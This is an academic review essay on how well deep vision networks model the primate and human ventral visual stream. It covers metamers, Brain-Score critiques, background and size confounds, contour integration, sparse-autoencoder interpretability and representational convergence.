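Adjusting the pixels can also show which differences between images a layer loses. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, borrowed the idea of metamers from research on colour. Metamers are physically different lights that look identical, such as a mixture of red and green light that looks the same as pure yellow light.

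To make a metamer for one layer of a network, the researchers adjusted a patch of white noise until the layer's activations almost equalled its activations for a natural image. Signals in these networks flow only forward, so every later layer also responds almost identically to the two images, and the network gives them the same label. Earlier layers can still respond differently. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched those for the natural image far better than activations for randomly paired photographs match each other, and the network chose the same label for both images.

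People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised metamers from the early layers, which looked much like the originals, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to guessing at the last stages. This happened in all ten standard networks, five of which had ranked between 1st and 59th on Brain-Score. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them had no detectable pattern.

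The layers that predict IT best usually lie deep in the network. A regression from such a layer must make the same prediction for a photograph and its metamer, because both produce the same activations in that layer. If a person sees a dog in one and noise in the other, some part of the visual system must respond differently to them, and IT is a likely place. If IT does, the regression is wrong about at least one of the two images. Feather and colleagues did not record from IT, so this error is inferred.

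Such a layer could still score well. For example, suppose an IT neuron responds to feature *a* of an image, and a network unit responds to the average of features *a* and *b*. In natural photographs, *a* and *b* are nearly always equal, so the unit predicts the neuron almost perfectly. The unit has the same value, 1, for a photograph with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as for an image with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, but the neuron's response falls from 1 to 0. The photographs in the test set would not reveal this difference.

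Brain-Score did not capture these differences either. For 26 networks, the researchers compared the score for each area with the recognisability of metamers made from the layer that fitted the area best. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Given the measurement noise, the correlation for IT could have been as high as 0.92.

Metamers were also hard for people to recognise when they came from networks trained without labels, from HMAX, or from networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made them much more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. In adversarial training, the computer searches for small changes to each image that would mislead the network, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

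Resistance to misleading images does not fully explain the improvement. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted them equally well, but the one that blurred its feature maps before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers than the one that began with a fixed set of V1-like filters. A V1-like front end therefore doesn't by itself make the later layers lose the same information that people lose.

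Other networks also failed to recognise late metamers. Across 219 layers, the metamers that were hard for people were largely the ones that were hard for other networks, so much of what a late layer discards is peculiar to its network. People might have metamers of their own, but nobody can synthesise them without access to all the activity in a brain. The researchers argue that such peculiarities can't be an unavoidable part of recognition, since changes to training and design reduced them.

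Passing the test would prove little, because a network that copied its input unchanged would also pass: its metamers would be copies of the photographs. If a layer fails, its features are not enough to explain human recognition, but the brain may still have them.

### Prediction from confounded features

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues against inferring that a network is similar to the visual system because it predicts the system's responses. It distinguishes prediction-based experiments, which score a model over a varied set of images, from controlled experiments, which change one property at a time to test a hypothesis. In a prediction-based experiment, a network that responds to texture can predict neurons that respond to shape, because texture and shape are correlated in photographs.

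Some of the data behind Brain-Score come from controlled changes to the images. The macaque images vary the size, position and angle of each object, and one behavioural data set compares photographs with line drawings. Bowers and colleagues object that the benchmark averages over these conditions, which discards the information that could show which features matter. They also point out that the competing networks usually differ in design, training images and learning method at once, so a difference in score rarely has a clear cause.

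The strongest claim Bowers and his co-authors make is that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychological research on vision. In their response to the commentaries published with the article, they report general agreement that current networks explain many psychological findings poorly, and that training on tasks and images closer to human experience may help. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much good predictions matter in the meantime.

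Feather and colleagues argued in their 2025 proposal for a NeuroAI Turing Test that controlled experiments fit within their framework as one more choice of measure. They do, but a model could also pass by predicting responses to photographs, so a researcher could stop there without running a controlled experiment. Bowers and colleagues, in turn, have to account for the V4 result of Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who manipulated the images and found that AlexNet's predictions still held for most sites. The match in V4 therefore cannot rest only on features that happen to occur together in photographs, although the experiment does not identify the features it rests on.

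### The dispute over backgrounds

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used Brain-Score's own IT recordings to test one possible confound. Some of the 3,200 images show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual regression to the other images and tested it on 168 such pairs. In the control condition, the network received the image the monkey had seen, and in the swap condition, it received the same object from the same viewpoint on another background.

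The share of variance explained fell by more than half in the swap condition for the networks Malhotra and Bowers tested. They conclude that a large part of the IT score comes from features that don't belong to the object. They add that the rest may not reflect object recognition either, since texture could account for some of it.

Feather and colleagues answer this criticism by pointing out that IT itself carries information about more than category. They cite an earlier experiment by Hong and colleagues that showed this for features such as an object's position.

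A simple calculation supports their reply. Suppose a site's response is the sum of an object part and an independent background part, and the background accounts for a share *b* of the variance. Given the wrong background, a perfect model of the site gets the object part right and the background part wrong. Its predictions then correlate with the real responses at 1 − *b*, so it explains (1 − *b*)² of the variance. If *b* is 0.3, a perfect model of IT would explain only 49% of the variance in the swap condition, about half its usual score.

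The drop doesn't by itself show a mismatch with IT, but it does show that the score is not the pure measure of object recognition that Brain-Score's users often take it to be. Whether the networks use backgrounds too much depends on *b*, and the existing recordings could settle this. Researchers could predict one monkey's response to an object on one background from the other monkey's response to the same object on a different background, and check whether accuracy falls as far as it did for the networks. An equal fall would favour Feather and colleagues' view, while a much smaller one would fit Linsley and colleagues' finding that accurate networks responded to backgrounds where face-selective IT neurons did not.

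### Changing the size of the object

IT neurons keep much of their preference for an object when its size changes. In *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that predict IT well share this tolerance. They compared a modernised HMAX with AlexNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The new HMAX learns its filters from photographs but, like the original, pools over neighbouring sizes as well as neighbouring positions.

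Under the ordinary Brain-Score procedure, HMAX and the standard convolutional networks predicted the IT recordings about equally well. When the regression was fitted only to images showing the object at its reference size, then tested on images showing it at 0.75 to 1.35 times that size, the scores of the standard convolutional networks fell substantially, but those of HMAX did not.

This test may have changed more than size. The fitting images had to show the object at exactly its reference size. In this image set, those are probably the easiest images, which also fix position and angle, because the harder images vary all three at random. If so, the standard networks failed to generalise across a mixture of changes, and we would learn less about size in particular.

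A second test isolated the effect of size better. V4 neurons that respond to curved contours keep their preferences when the shape changes size. The researchers showed the networks the same kind of shapes at four sizes and measured how much each unit's response changed with size. They then tested whether the spread of these values across units differed from that of V4 neurons in published data.

| Network and layer | Typical change in response with size | Difference from V4 (*p*) |
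|---|---|---|
| Modernised HMAX, second pooling stage | 0.080 | 0.21 |
| Vision transformer, best layer | 0.156 | < 0.001 |
| AlexNet, best layer | 0.609 | 0.0004 |
| ResNet-18, best layer | 0.754 | < 0.001 |

The standard networks differed from V4 even with their best layer chosen afterwards. A middle layer can evidently predict V4's responses to photographs without sharing one of V4's best-known properties. The HMAX result means only that a comparison with 80 neurons found no difference.

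In a behavioural test, the models saw one example of an unfamiliar Korean character and then had to tell that character from a similar one when the size changed. Characters ranged from half a degree to five degrees across. HMAX did as well as people had in an earlier experiment, and the standard convolutional networks did markedly worse.

HMAX's success is less informative than the other models' failure because its designers built in the property being tested. Its training also included an objective that rewarded similar responses to the same image at neighbouring sizes, from about half to twice the original. HMAX was therefore trained on resized images, even though its classification images were all one size, and the results do not separate the effect of the pooling from that of the objective. HMAX also has 129 million weights, compared with ResNet-18's 12 million, and the results come from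 a single run.

Recording brain responses to unfamiliar kinds of image is a more direct check. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (2026) compared such recordings from human visual cortex with 70 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that were more accurate on unfamiliar images than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict also explained the recordings better. This kind of robustness did not correlate with metamer recognisability in the 2023 study (ρ was about −0.17), so a network can do better on one test without doing better on the other.

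### Broken outlines and the Gestalt benchmark

Contour integration is the grouping of separate pieces into a whole outline. It lets a person recognise a pan from a drawing whose outline is broken into short pieces. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 networks on objects whose outlines were broken up to different degrees. The people remained highly accurate, while most of the networks did barely better than chance. Only networks trained on billions of images came near human performance.

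Doshi (2025) reports that standard convolutional networks do not integrate contours as people do after ordinary training on objects, but can after fine-tuning. It helped if receptive fields grew gradually from layer to layer and if the network was most sensitive to gentle curves, of around 20 degrees. A purely feedforward network could then link the pieces of a contour, which many researchers had thought required recurrent connections.

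Networks that perform well on such a task may still do it differently from people. Brain-Score includes a Gestalt benchmark, and Marin Dujmović and colleagues reported in August 2026 that networks with good scores on it do not group parts the way people do. The work was a poster at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, with Bowers listed as the presenter (CCN, *All Posters*, 2026). A poster is weaker evidence than a full paper, but its conclusion is consistent with the argument that Bowers and colleagues made in 2023 about averaged scores.

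A network can get a good score without human-like grouping by using cues in the individual pieces. For example, a benchmark might show objects made of short line segments. A person joins the segments into an outline, while a network might recognise the object from the positions of the segments alone, and the two could be equally accurate. Turning each segment to a random angle without moving it would break the outline but leave the positions unchanged, so the person's accuracy should fall much further than the network's.

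## What a match tells about how the network works

Matching a layer to a visual area might also help explain the layer, if neuroscientists know what that area does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that researchers understand the brain much better than they understand deep networks, and they want to use the brain to interpret the networks.

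Feather and colleagues, in their proposal for a NeuroAI Turing Test, assume nearly the opposite. They argue that explanations are much easier to look for in a network, where researchers can inspect every computation, than in a brain, where recordings are noisy and cover few neurons. Both views are partly right. Neuroscientists have studied V1 for over sixty years and can describe much of it with a short formula. They have no such formula for IT, so matching a network layer to IT cannot explain how the layer works.

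### What a high score establishes

A high linear predictivity score shows that a weighted sum of the layer's units can reproduce much of the area's response to new images. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, point out that this matters because, if two populations are invertible linear transforms of each other, a linear classifier can do equally well with either.

A good match also doesn't show what individual units respond to, because the regression can combine them linearly. Cao and Yamins note that a linear transform of a bank of Gabor filters need not contain a single Gabor filter. A layer could therefore in principle predict V1 perfectly without having one unit that looks like an edge detector. The regression weights don't show which units the network depends on either. If two units always respond identically, ridge regression gives each of them half the weight,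 even if the network depends on only one.

The score also doesn't measure whether the network uses the information that predicts the neural responses. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to grass and another that responds to a dog's head, and the network's "dog" output depends only on the head unit. If an IT site responds to grass, the regression will put all its weight on the grass unit and predict the site perfectly, even though switching that unit off would not change the label. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see how the output changes, which measuring linear predictivity does not involve.

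Sexton and Love replaced a layer's activity with brain activity and found that even signals from early visual areas worked best in late layers. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, treat this as an objection to one claim, that successive layers respond as successive brain areas do. They think this is the right kind of objection. Every model leaves things out, so critics should ask whether it is accurate about the features its users attribute to the brain.

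### Edge filters in a first layer

AlexNet's first layer is the easiest place to carry knowledge over from the brain. Its filters are 11 pixels wide and apply directly to the image, so anyone can print the weights as small pictures. Many of them look like Gabor filters, which have the formula

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2) · cos(2π*f*(*x* cos θ + *y* sin θ))

where *x* and *y* are positions in the image, *f* sets how closely the stripes are spaced and θ sets their angle. The first factor fades the stripes out away from the centre.

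The formula lets a reader work out what a filter will do without running the network. For example, if a filter with *f* = 0.5 is shown stripes with the same spacing, centred on the filter, its response falls to about 27% of its maximum when the stripes are 30 degrees from the preferred angle, and to practically zero at 90 degrees. In the second part of their work, Cao and Yamins say that this makes the Gabor model intelligible, because people can see how a change to the filters would change the behaviour. The formula and the experiments with stripes come from V1 research, and both apply unchanged to the artificial filter.

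But these filters are visible in the weights, so finding them doesn't require a brain score. They are also common. Cao and Yamins describe an earlier model by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, a one-layer network that developed similar patterns when it only had to transmit natural images with as little activity as possible. Finding edge filters in a network therefore reveals little about what is special to it.

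The match would be more useful in layers whose filters cannot be viewed directly. For example, the fifth layer of VGG-19 fits V1 best, and about 20 of its 256 feature maps accounted for most of the prediction. A sensible next step is to show the network striped patterns and check whether those 20 maps are tuned like V1 neurons. The score only narrows down which maps to test, so the experiment is needed to explain what they do. It would not cover the other 236 maps, which may matter just as much to the network.

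### A layer that matches IT

The VGG16 layer that Bonnen and colleagues matched to IT has 512 feature maps. Fitting it to IT produces a list of weights for each recording site, with no description of what any weight means. Some IT neurons respond to pictures with no obvious feature in common. Even if a regression predicted such a neuron exactly, the researcher would have a very long sum and still be unable to say in words what the neuron responds to.

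Colaço and colleagues report a standard complaint that researchers who use networks to explain the brain are explaining one thing they do not understand with another. They separate two problems that this complaint combines: the network's own organisation is hard to understand, and the mapping from the network to the brain is hard to interpret. Progress on one need not help with the other.

Some knowledge about IT carries over to a layer that matches it. According to Cao and Yamins, a simple classifier can read an object's position, size and pose from IT, as well as its category. A matching layer should contain this information too, even though the network was trained only to identify the category, and researchers can check by training classifiers on the layer. Similarly, a unit that matches neurons in a face-selective patch is a good candidate for a face detector. That label still needs testing,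 because late layers respond almost identically to photographs and to noise-like metamers, and a "face unit" may respond to images that no person would call a face.

These are hypotheses about content. They don't say how the layer computes the content, or what the network does with it afterwards.

### When a network counts as an explanation

Cao and Yamins defend the view that some convolutional networks are mechanistic models of the ventral stream. They start from a criterion that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011. By this criterion, a model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to identifiable parts and activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Artificial units differ from neurons in many ways, so Cao and Yamins add two conditions for deciding which differences matter.

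One condition is that the model must run and produce the behaviour in question when given new images, which guards against leaving out something essential. The other is that the model must map onto a monkey through the same class of transform that maps one monkey onto another. Cao and Yamins set this standard, and Thobani and colleagues later tested it. If predicting one animal from another takes a weighted sum, then a weighted sum of model units is also acceptable, and is as mechanistic as the comparison allows.

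Cao and Yamins's conditions exclude a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to imitate a single neuron in the cortex. It predicts the neuron's output very well, but its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. The Gabor model of V1 meets the conditions because its units map onto V1 neurons and it can process any image. Cao and Yamins conclude that deep convolutional networks can also meet them in some circumstances. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) puts the conclusion more strongly, as evidence of a true mechanistic correspondence between the network and the ventral visual pathway.

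The weak point is that researchers have not settled which class of transform is right. Cao and Yamins chose weighted sums provisionally and said nobody had enough recordings to confirm the choice. Thobani and colleagues have since found that a mapping with a nonlinear step does better than weighted sums between mice, though not between people.

Höfling and colleagues point out that networks with very different designs predicted the same fMRI data as well as people's responses agree with one another, so reaching that standard cannot identify one mechanism. Low scores are especially uninformative, because there are many more ways to resemble a brain slightly than closely. Their intuition is that a good model of V1 should not predict higher areas well with a weighted sum, since features grow more complex along the visual stream. A network layer that predicts V1 and the higher areas equally well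 is useful for predicting responses, but they would call it a computational model of V1 only if it also reproduced V1's pattern of relations to other areas and held up in experiments that test causes.

Cao and Yamins argue in reply that, whether or not anyone understands the units, a hard task leaves few workable solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it are likely to resemble each other. On this account, a late layer resembles IT because both have to support object recognition. Höfling and colleagues accept the principle but doubt that it explains the current scores, because brains and networks could both adapt to the strong regularities in photographs while solving the task in different ways. Linsley and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks fit IT worse also supports this doubt.

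If the argument about hard tasks is right, it explains why both the layer and IT have the character they do. It does not explain what a particular unit detects, or why the network mistook a boat for a plane.

Feather and colleagues see no conflict between prediction and understanding. They point out that models built from features people could interpret, such as Gabor filters and HMAX, have generally predicted neurons less well, and that how interpretable a model is depends partly on who is judging it. They propose finding networks that predict the brain and then looking for explanations inside them. They want any mechanism found this way to replicate across individuals, because otherwise it may be a quirk of one system. That requirement suits claims about the brain, but an explanation of one particular network also has to cover its quirks.

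Looking inside the network is also difficult. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, describes a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after interventions, and lists obstacles to finding one. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with its size. Twenty units have more than a million subsets that a researcher could switch off. Interventions can also lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of the network. Machine learning researchers have documented these problems in artificial networks, where they have complete access, so the same methods are unlikely to be more reliable in the brain.

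### Sparse-autoencoder features on the cortex

Mao and colleagues tried to make the match itself more informative by replacing a layer's units with features that people can describe. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. If *a* is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

*z* = max(0, *Wa* + *b*)

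and rebuilds the activations as *W*ᵀ*z*. Training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of *z*, so most features are zero for any one image. The method is popular because single units often respond to several unrelated things, while a single feature more often has one recognisable meaning.

The team trained a separate autoencoder on each layer of six vision networks, five transformers and a ResNet-50, with sixteen times as many features as activations. They then compared the features with fMRI responses from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each voxel, they found the feature whose activity across images correlated best with the voxel's, and took that feature's layer as the best match. They did not fit a regression between features and voxels, which removes one of the main worries about linear predictivity. The autoencoders learned their features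 from ImageNet photographs without any brain data, and each voxel is matched to a single feature that a person can inspect.

The headline correlation of 0.76 comes from the best voxel in the best person. The average for the CLIP transformer was 0.23, or about 5% of the variance before any correction for noise. Searching many features for the best match inflates the score a little. The transformer has 12 layers with 12,288 features each, and each person saw up to 9,000 images of their own, so even if no feature were related to the brain, the best one would reach about 0.05 by chance, well below the observed average.

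In the last layer of the CLIP transformer, the features that best matched regions selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded most to pictures of those things. This comes closer than a regression to identifying what a layer shares with an area, but it relies on judging each feature from the five images that activated it most, and neuroscientists already knew what these regions prefer.

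The layers also followed the usual order, with early layers matching V1 to V4 best and later layers matching the higher regions. In the CLIP transformer and one trained on ImageNet labels, layers 10 and 11 matched the higher regions better than layer 12 did, perhaps because the last layer is specialised for the training task. The final layer of SAM, a network trained to outline objects, matched early visual cortex and a scene region instead.

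Mao and colleagues support the order with a score between 0.87 and 0.94, but a network without that order might score almost as high. The score is the cosine between the voxels' best layers and a set of labels, which are 0 for voxels in V1 to V4 and 1 for voxels in higher regions. They describe no step that subtracts the averages. Without one, a network whose voxels all matched the *same* layer would score the square root of the share of voxels in higher regions, which is 0.84 if that share is 70%. Agreement with other methods is better evidence, but it varies. The layer maps resembled those from a standard regression fairly well for every transformer (0.68 to 0.84), but their similarity to maps from a third method was only 0.22 for SAM and for MAE, a network that learned to fill in missing patches.

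Mao and colleagues projected the activity of each layer of the CLIP transformer onto the cortex through the matched features. The projected activity appeared in early visual areas for the first layers, then shifted to higher regions, and finally appeared in both. They infer that the network turns simple information into abstract information and later rebuilds the simple kind. The maps are consistent with this, but each layer has its own autoencoder, so a change between two layers may partly reflect the different sets of features. Removing the early features and checking whether the late ones disappear would be a direct test.

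Mao and colleagues kept the autoencoder's settings fixed and acknowledge that other settings might change the results. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) supports this concern, noting from a survey of earlier work that the features an autoencoder recovers depend on its design and on how researchers evaluate it. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". Training several autoencoders on the same layer and checking whether a voxel keeps the same kind of feature would show how much of the map to trust.

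*BrainExplore* (2025) applies the method to the brain by training a sparse autoencoder on fMRI activity. The researchers had only about 10,000 real samples, so they added about 120,000 responses that another model had predicted from images. Some of the patterns the autoencoder found could therefore come from that model rather than the brain.

### Whether different networks learn the same features

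If separate networks learn the same features, an explanation found in one should help with the others, and knowledge from neuroscience would apply most naturally to features that brains share too. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of the idea that networks learn the same features, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that networks become more alike as they become more capable, whatever their design or type of data, because they all converge on the same picture of the world.

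*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the trend toward convergence comes from the size of the networks. Wide layers score higher by chance. On CKA, a similarity measure related to RSA, two unrelated layers with 100 equally varying dimensions each would score about 0.1 on 1,000 images. Deep networks also score higher because they have more layers to compare and only the best-scoring layers are reported.

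To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images in one network so that its responses no longer lined up with the other's. After each shuffle they chose the best layers again and recalculated the final score. They then counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling produced. With this correction, the trend with size largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity such as CKA. Larger networks were still more alike in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

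The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend, which leaves overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. All sides still find agreement about neighbours, but this doesn't show that the networks share features. For example, two networks might both place huskies next to wolves, one because of the fur and the other because of the snow.

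Networks can also be similar because they share a design. In language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between networks with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less alike. Vision networks gave a different result under a different measure. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke each of 162 networks into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other networks. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum.

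That study is the most directly relevant to features. On a scale where 1 means that a dimension recurred perfectly, the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while independent runs on a single network reached a median of 0.84. Volunteers looked at the images that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and said what, if anything, the images had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones, which mostly grouped images by a concept such as animals or food. The networks' design, training task, training images, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were shared.

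This supports Feather and colleagues' advice to look for what replicates, since the shared dimensions are the ones people can interpret and are associated with a better fit to IT. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much to how a network arranges images (the correlation between sharing and contribution was 0.01). They resemble the units that Muzellec and Kar could not predict from IT. An explanation of a network based only on what it shares with brains and other networks would leave out these dimensions, which people also found hardest to describe.
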